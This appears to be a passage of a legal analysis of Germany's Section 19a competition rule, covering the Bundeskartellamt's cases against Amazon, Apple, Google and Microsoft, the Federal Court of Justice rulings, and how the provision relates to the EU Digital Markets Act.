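The Bundeskartellamt also ordered Amazon to surrender almost €59 million. This was a disgorgement of benefits, which takes away what a company gained from breaking the law. Wolters Kluwer's commentary incorrectly calls it a fine. The order was the authority's first use of this power since a 2023 reform made it easier to apply. The law now presumes that the gain is at least 1 per cent of the company's German turnover from the products or services concerned. Without that presumption, the authority would have to estimate what Amazon would have earned had there been no price caps, and economists could dispute that estimate at length.

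Chambers' *Dawn of disgorgement*, a commentary by the law firm Blomstein, criticises how the authority used the presumption. According to the commentary, the authority had not explained how it reached €59 million or which revenues it counted. If it took 1 per cent, the turnover would be about €5.9 billion, but that figure is only worked out backwards from the payment. Critics also argue that companies will find the presumption almost impossible to rebut. Blomstein describes the €59 million as a first tranche, so the payment may grow.

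The BGH will hear Amazon's appeal (KVB 13/26) on 26 January 2027, according to Schebitz (2026), *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*. It will be the court's first hearing on a prohibition under Section 19a, because its two earlier rulings concerned designations.

### Microsoft has faced no conduct proceeding

The Bundeskartellamt has not opened a conduct proceeding against Microsoft. The Bundesregierung counted seven such proceedings up to April 2026 and named none against Microsoft, and there is no sign of one since. *Bundeskartellamt nimmt Apple und Amazon weiter ins Visier* (Nicolas, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Temu and Vodafone as the companies in the main cases of the authority's 2025/26 annual report.

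Designation has so far had no direct legal consequence for Microsoft. The government believes that the examples in Section 19a can lead designated companies to adjust their conduct before anyone opens a case. Microsoft may have done so, but the absence of cases does not prove it, because the authority may have been busy with other work.

### Has Section 19a made cases faster?

The German government concluded in April 2026 that Section 19a had achieved the speed lawmakers wanted. The five designations took less than 1 year and 3 months on average, compared with a forecast of two years, and each took less than 1 year and 10 months. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) needed 1 year and 9 months for Amazon's appeal and 1 year and 11 months for Apple's. Lawmakers had expected appeals to take at least three years under the old route. The completed conduct proceedings took 2 years and 2 months on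 average. The government contrasted this record with the older Facebook case, which took 8 years and 7 months.

The figures for designations are fairly convincing, although designation alone does not prohibit any conduct. The figures for conduct proceedings are much weaker. The government was evaluating a law that an earlier government had proposed, and it had only three completed cases to consider. All three were against Alphabet and ended in improvements that the company made or promised. When a company cooperates, the authority does not have to issue a full prohibition decision, and both sides avoid a lawsuit.

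The Facebook case is also a single, unusually long one, and most of that time passed after the Bundeskartellamt had made its decision. It is fairer to compare the new average with the 2 years and 11 months the authority took to decide, which is only nine months longer.

The government's average also leaves out three proceedings that its report listed as pending. The authority decided two of them in 2026, Amazon's in February and Apple's in August. Apple's took 4 years and 2 months from opening to commitments. Amazon's, which began under the old rules, took 3 years and 3 months after the authority extended it to Section 19a. Including both raises the average to roughly 2 years and 9 months, almost as long as the authority spent on Facebook, so the nine-month saving nearly disappears.

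Five cases are too few to prove that Section 19a saves no time, and these might have taken longer under the old law. Google may also have settled because the Bundeskartellamt could have prohibited its conduct without proving dominance. If so, Section 19a saves time mainly by avoiding years of litigation, and the length of the proceedings is the wrong measure of that saving.

### The forecasts of 2020

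The government forecast that two proceedings would end in an order within five years, a figure Podszun cited in 2020. By the end of that period, on 19 January 2026, the Bundeskartellamt had made commitments binding in two decisions against Google, one on data and one on maps and car services. It had not yet prohibited any practice under Section 19a; the Amazon decision came 17 days later. The forecast was therefore about right if commitment decisions count as orders, and too high if only prohibitions do. If it was meant to include designations, it was far too low.

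Podszun expected Section 19a to have only a limited effect. The number of orders is not a good measure of that effect, because Meta changed its headset accounts without an order. He also predicted that the revised Section 20 would matter more. Whether he was right depends on how many dependent companies have since used Section 20 against their business partners, which the record under Section 19a doesn't show.

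Podszun's warning about lengthy proceedings concerned a draft to which parliament then added examples, so the later cases do not test it directly. They do cast some doubt on whether examples shorten proceedings. The Apple case concerned self-preferencing, which is the first practice on the list and has examples attached. It still took longer than the Amazon case did after being extended to Section 19a, even though the Amazon case concerned price caps, which no listed example mentions. The type of conduct in Apple's case was probably easy to recognise. Deciding what a fair consent prompt looks like, which meant weighing publishers' interests against privacy, was bound to take longer, and more examples in the statute would not have helped much.

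Podszun's remark at the 2020 hearing that a company answers a prohibition with its next programming interface has proved more accurate. Nineteen months after Google made commitments on car services, the authority was asking carmakers about a new Google software kit. The case is not an exact match, because Google had made commitments rather than received a prohibition, and its new offer may be an improvement. The carmakers and rival map providers now answering the authority's questions are best placed to judge whether it is.

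## What did the Federal Court of Justice decide, and is Section 19a needed beside the DMA?

The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) has ruled on Section 19a twice. On 23 April 2024 it rejected Amazon's appeal against its designation (KVB 56/22), and on 18 March 2025 it rejected Apple's (KVB 61/23). The European Commission had already designated both companies as gatekeepers under the DMA. The court held that Section 19a could still apply alongside EU law, but its reasoning may make it harder for the Bundeskartellamt to prohibit practices quickly.

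### What makes a company paramount

Amazon told the court that lawmakers had designed Section 19a for digital ecosystems that users cannot easily leave. It described itself as a retailer with warehouses and staff, and said its customers and sellers also do business in many other places.

The full ruling, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Überragende marktübergreifende Bedeutung für den Wettbewerb* (2024), takes a broader view. A company has paramount significance if its size, resources and central strategic position allow it to influence other companies' business considerably, or to keep expanding into new markets and sectors. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that Amazon's surveys on how widely shoppers and sellers use other channels were correct, but still did not accept a high-street shop or a seller's own website as comparable to an online marketplace. They likened using these alternatives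 to doing research in a library instead of using a search engine.

Amazon also argued that its platforms were too small a part of the group, because its marketplace and advertising brought in less than 30 per cent of revenue. The judges replied that the words "to a significant extent" exclude only companies whose platform business is entirely marginal, either within the group or compared with rivals. The marketplace alone brought in 22 per cent of Amazon's worldwide revenue in 2021.

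The court then weighed the five statutory factors together. Amazon's shop, marketplace, logistics, advertising and cloud services support one another, and its annual profit rose from $3 billion in 2017 to $33.4 billion in 2021. Amazon can see data from its customers and from the sellers it competes with. The court found that Amazon dominates the German market for marketplace services to commercial sellers. It also found support in the DMA, since two Amazon platforms exceeded the EU thresholds while none of Amazon's rivals on that German market had become a gatekeeper.

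### Why an abstract risk is enough

Amazon wanted the Bundeskartellamt to prove that the company posed a concrete danger to competition, but the court considered an abstract risk sufficient. The five factors describe what a company has and can do, not how it behaves. Concrete danger or actual harm matters only when the authority wants to forbid a practice.

The judges also relied on the purpose of the law. Lawmakers had split the procedure into two steps so that the authority could intervene early once a danger appeared. If it had to prove the danger at the first step, it would lose that advantage. The judges said the size and length of Amazon's case showed this "impressively".

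Amazon objected that designation is itself a burden, because it can influence investment decisions and forces a company to prepare organisationally and financially. The court considered this burden small because designation imposes no duties. Microsoft's experience so far supports the court, but this argument cannot justify a prohibition, which does impose duties.

The judges also found the test precise enough. A law may use terms that need interpretation, as long as the companies concerned can work out their legal position and adjust their conduct. The judges considered "paramount significance" no less precise than "abuse" or "relevant market", especially as the statute lists five factors to explain it. The comparison is fair, although courts had spent decades clarifying those older terms and nobody had yet interpreted this one. When Podszun complained about loose wording in 2020, he meant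 the prohibitions, which this case did not test.

Amazon also challenged the rule that only the BGH hears these appeals. The court answered that the constitution guarantees access to a court but not to several levels of courts. Parliament could make the highest court the first instance if it had a good reason, and it had one here. Under the ordinary route, disputes about suspending a decision during an appeal could alone take more than a year.

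### How Section 19a fits under Article 1(6)(b)

Article 1(5) of the DMA forbids member states to impose further obligations on gatekeepers in order to keep markets fair and contestable, meaning open to challenge by newcomers. Article 1(6)(b) nevertheless permits national competition rules that prohibit "other forms of unilateral conduct", even if these add to gatekeepers' obligations. Unilateral conduct is what a company does without an agreement with others. Germany may therefore apply Section 19a to gatekeepers if it is a competition rule, but not if it is a form of platform regulation with the same aim as the DMA.

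The judges based the distinction between competition rules and the DMA on recitals 10 and 11, part of the DMA's explanatory introduction. The recitals describe competition rules as requiring an authority to assess a company's market position and conduct case by case, including the likely effects, and as allowing the company to defend its conduct on grounds of efficiency or objective justification. The DMA's duties apply regardless of the effects in the individual case.

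The court applied this in several steps:

- **Purpose:** Section 19a protects open markets and the competitive process, much as Article 102 does, and parliament placed it among the rules on dominance and abuse.
- **Target:** It deals with the power of a few individual companies and does not subject a whole sector to uniform rules.
- **Assessment:** The Bundeskartellamt has discretion, must act proportionately and must always consider whether the conduct is justified, including any benefits for competition.
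- **Reach:** It covers conduct outside the DMA. Article 6(5) of the DMA forbids a gatekeeper to favour its own products in ranking and related functions, while Section 19a can cover any self-preferencing by a company that controls access to a market.

Franck and Peitz (2021), in *Section 19a of the Reformed German Competition Act*, had called the provision the "functional equivalent" of the proposed DMA. The court answered a narrower question. Two laws can serve much the same function and still differ in how an authority has to justify its decisions, and that difference is decisive under Article 1(6)(b).

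The third step slows proceedings, however. The judges wrote that even when a practice matches one of the examples in the statute, the authority must assess all the circumstances before prohibiting it. Parliament had added those examples to make proceedings faster, but Section 19a falls within Article 1(6)(b) because of this careful assessment.

In 2020, before the Commission had published its proposal for the DMA, Podszun recommended keeping both the individual order and the defence of justification. The court later relied on these two features. With automatic prohibitions, Section 19a would have resembled the DMA much more closely and been harder to defend.

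Finally, Amazon argued that its new duties as a gatekeeper, in force since 7 March 2024, had reduced its power. The court compared this with ordinary competition law, where a dominant company has special duties because it is dominant. It would make no sense if those duties ended its dominance. The DMA will therefore matter only when the Bundeskartellamt wants to prohibit something.

### The questions left for the next case

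A court of last instance must normally refer an open question of EU law to the European Court of Justice. The BGH did not, because it considered the meaning of Article 1(6)(b) clear beyond reasonable doubt. EU lawmakers had inserted the clause with Section 19a in mind. Deciding without a referral avoided the kind of delay seen in the Facebook case.

That reasoning is strong for designations but less conclusive for prohibitions. Some legal scholars have since argued that the DMA's aim of harmonising rules requires a narrow reading of the second step, prohibition. The BGH answered in the Apple case that this could matter only once there was a prohibition to review. It will have one to review in January 2027, when it hears the appeal against Amazon's price-cap order.

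The same appeal could revive an argument based on the EU's E-Commerce Directive, which limits how far a member state may restrict an online service based in another member state. The judges held that a designation does not restrict any particular service, so they did not have to decide whether the directive's exception for competition law covers Section 19a. An order about prices on Amazon's marketplace, however, does concern a particular service.

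Podszun and Sarah Hinck discussed the ruling in a journal article, *Beyond DMA* (2025). According to its database abstract, the court treated Section 19a as competition law that is distinct from the DMA but complements it, so national rules for platforms can coexist with EU regulation. The abstract also contrasts Germany's qualitative, cross-market assessment with the DMA's numerical thresholds and stricter approach. It describes the ruling but does not show whether Podszun agreed with every step of the court's reasoning.

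### What the Apple ruling added

Apple's case could show whether Section 19a works without dominance, which Amazon's could not because Amazon was dominant on at least one market. According to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Feststellung der überragenden marktübergreifenden Bedeutung für den Wettbewerb* (2025), Apple took 45 to 50 per cent of German smartphone revenue in both 2019 and 2020. German law presumes dominance from a share of 40 per cent. But Samsung was not far behind by revenue and sold more phones, and the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi had quickly established itself after entering the market in 2019.

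The judges could not say with certainty that Apple dominated the smartphone market, though they thought it highly likely that it dominated the tablet market. They left both questions open because designation does not require dominance on any market. Apple met the other four factors to a high degree, and a strong position that falls short of dominance can still count in the overall assessment. In an ordinary abuse case, the Bundeskartellamt would have had to settle whether Apple was dominant. Section 19a removed that need, as lawmakers had intended.

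Apple also presented itself mainly as a maker of devices, which brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue. The judges pointed out that iPhone buyers also pay for the operating system and access to the App Store. They held that a multi-sided market does not need to host sales. A platform only has to direct one group's attention to another or make it technically possible for them to interact, as an operating system does for phone owners and app developers. The court cited a 2022 article by Podszun, among other legal literature, for the view that operating systems are multi-sided markets.

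The court held the authority to a stricter standard on data access. Access counts only if a company is able, both in practice and legally, to collect and use the data. The judges took into account that Apple restricts its own access to much of its users' personal data, but still found that it had a great deal of other data relevant to competition.

Apple pointed to the changes it had made under the DMA, such as allowing other app stores on iPhones. The judges saw no sign that these had weakened its own store. Android phones have long allowed alternatives, yet Google's Play Store has kept 90 to 100 per cent of the market for Android app stores. Apple also warned its users about apps from outside its store. This suggests that, to succeed in a future challenge, a company would need evidence that users and developers had actually switched, and that new options in the settings would not be enough.

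### How the two regimes differ

Commentators sometimes blur the two regimes. Wolters Kluwer's *German Federal Court of Justice Confirms Amazon as Gatekeeper*, for instance, applies the EU term to a German designation. The legal differences are considerable:

| | Section 19a | DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Who is caught | Companies with paramount significance, after an assessment of qualitative factors | Gatekeepers, mainly on the basis of turnover and user numbers |
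| Services covered | Potentially everything the company offers in Germany | Only the platform services that the Commission names |
| Do duties apply automatically? | No, the Bundeskartellamt must first issue an order or make commitments binding | Yes, after a transition period |
| Defence | Objective justification, which the company must prove | No general defence of justification in the individual case |
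| Who enforces it | Bundeskartellamt, with an appeal to the BGH | European Commission, with an appeal to the EU courts |

The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Digital Markets Regulation Compliance* (2024) contrasts the DMA's self-executing duties with the tailored orders under Section 19a. The DMA should therefore be faster for the practices it lists. Section 19a is more useful for practices the DMA does not list, or for services the Commission has not designated.

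The Federal Court of Justice stressed that Section 19a can apply to companies that are not gatekeepers under the DMA, but all five companies designated in Germany are also DMA gatekeepers. So far, Section 19a has covered services and practices that the DMA does not, but it has not covered any additional companies.

Google's data commitments show how the two regimes can work together. They extend the DMA's consent rule to other Google services, so the German authority did not have to create a competing standard.

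### Should Germany keep Section 19a?

Amazon wants EU rules to replace the German provision, and it told the government so while officials were preparing their 2026 report on Section 19a. In the English version of its submission, *Innovation, competition and consumer value*, Amazon argues that overlapping rules create legal uncertainty and use up resources that could go into innovation. Its main example is its pricing system, which it says the Commission has already investigated and which is also the subject of an inquiry under the DMA. Amazon also reminds the government of its promise to cut the cost of bureaucracy for businesses by 25 per cent.

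*Germany's Mini-DMA Targets Amazon* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, similarly argues that the Bundeskartellamt's case conflicts with the DMA, which the EU created to supervise such conduct uniformly. It also argues that the price controls are a form of discounting that benefits competition, but this second objection is to the authority's view of price caps and would be just as relevant if the Commission had brought the case.

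The complaint about overlap is partly justified, because the DMA covers Amazon's marketplace and the BGH acknowledged that the practices listed in Section 19a and the DMA overlap. But several investigations into one pricing system do not prove that both laws impose the same duty. Article 5(3) of the DMA forbids a gatekeeper to stop sellers from charging different prices elsewhere. It does not expressly address a cap on what they charge on the gatekeeper's own marketplace, although it might cover a system that penalises sellers for cheaper offers elsewhere.

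Abolishing Section 19a would also give Amazon only limited relief, because the Bundeskartellamt based its price-cap order on Section 19 and Article 102 as well, and the DMA leaves both in place. Amazon would still face two authorities, but the German one would have to prove dominance in every case.

The warning about a divided single market is harder to dismiss. According to the more reliable account, Apple's new consent prompt will apply only to users in Germany, so developers will have to deal with different versions within the EU. Meta, by contrast, changed its headset accounts in other countries too. The risk of conflicting orders is smaller, because Article 1(7) of the DMA forbids national authorities to take decisions that conflict with a Commission decision under it. But companies can still face extra duties in one country, and the burden would grow if more member states adopted their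 own versions of Section 19a.

The government defended Section 19a in its April 2026 report as a different kind of rule, which reaches services and practices outside the DMA, including new AI services. The BGH's rulings support the legal part of this claim, and Google's data commitments support the practical part. The other cases are weaker evidence because several began before the DMA's duties applied, so nobody knows what the Commission would have done about them.

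The argument about AI is plausible but largely untested. A Section 19a designation covers the whole company, so the Bundeskartellamt could examine a new chatbot from Google or Microsoft without designating either company again. Under the DMA, the Commission would first have to establish that the chatbot belongs to a service it has named, or name the chatbot separately. No completed Section 19a case has been about a chatbot. The closest was about Google's bundle for cars, which included a voice assistant. The advantage is also limited to the five designated companies. Before using Section 19a against OpenAI, for example, the authority would have to designate it, which would require showing that it is active on multi-sided markets or networks to a significant extent.

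The case for keeping Section 19a is stronger than the case for abolishing it, provided the Bundeskartellamt uses it mainly where the DMA does not apply. The overlap is hard to defend when the authority pursues a practice the Commission is already dealing with effectively.

Abolishing Section 19a has found little support in Berlin. The AI commission that Podszun co-chaired collectively backed enforcing both Section 19a and the DMA, and the government's bill for the twelfth amendment to the GWB would leave the Section 19a powers unchanged.
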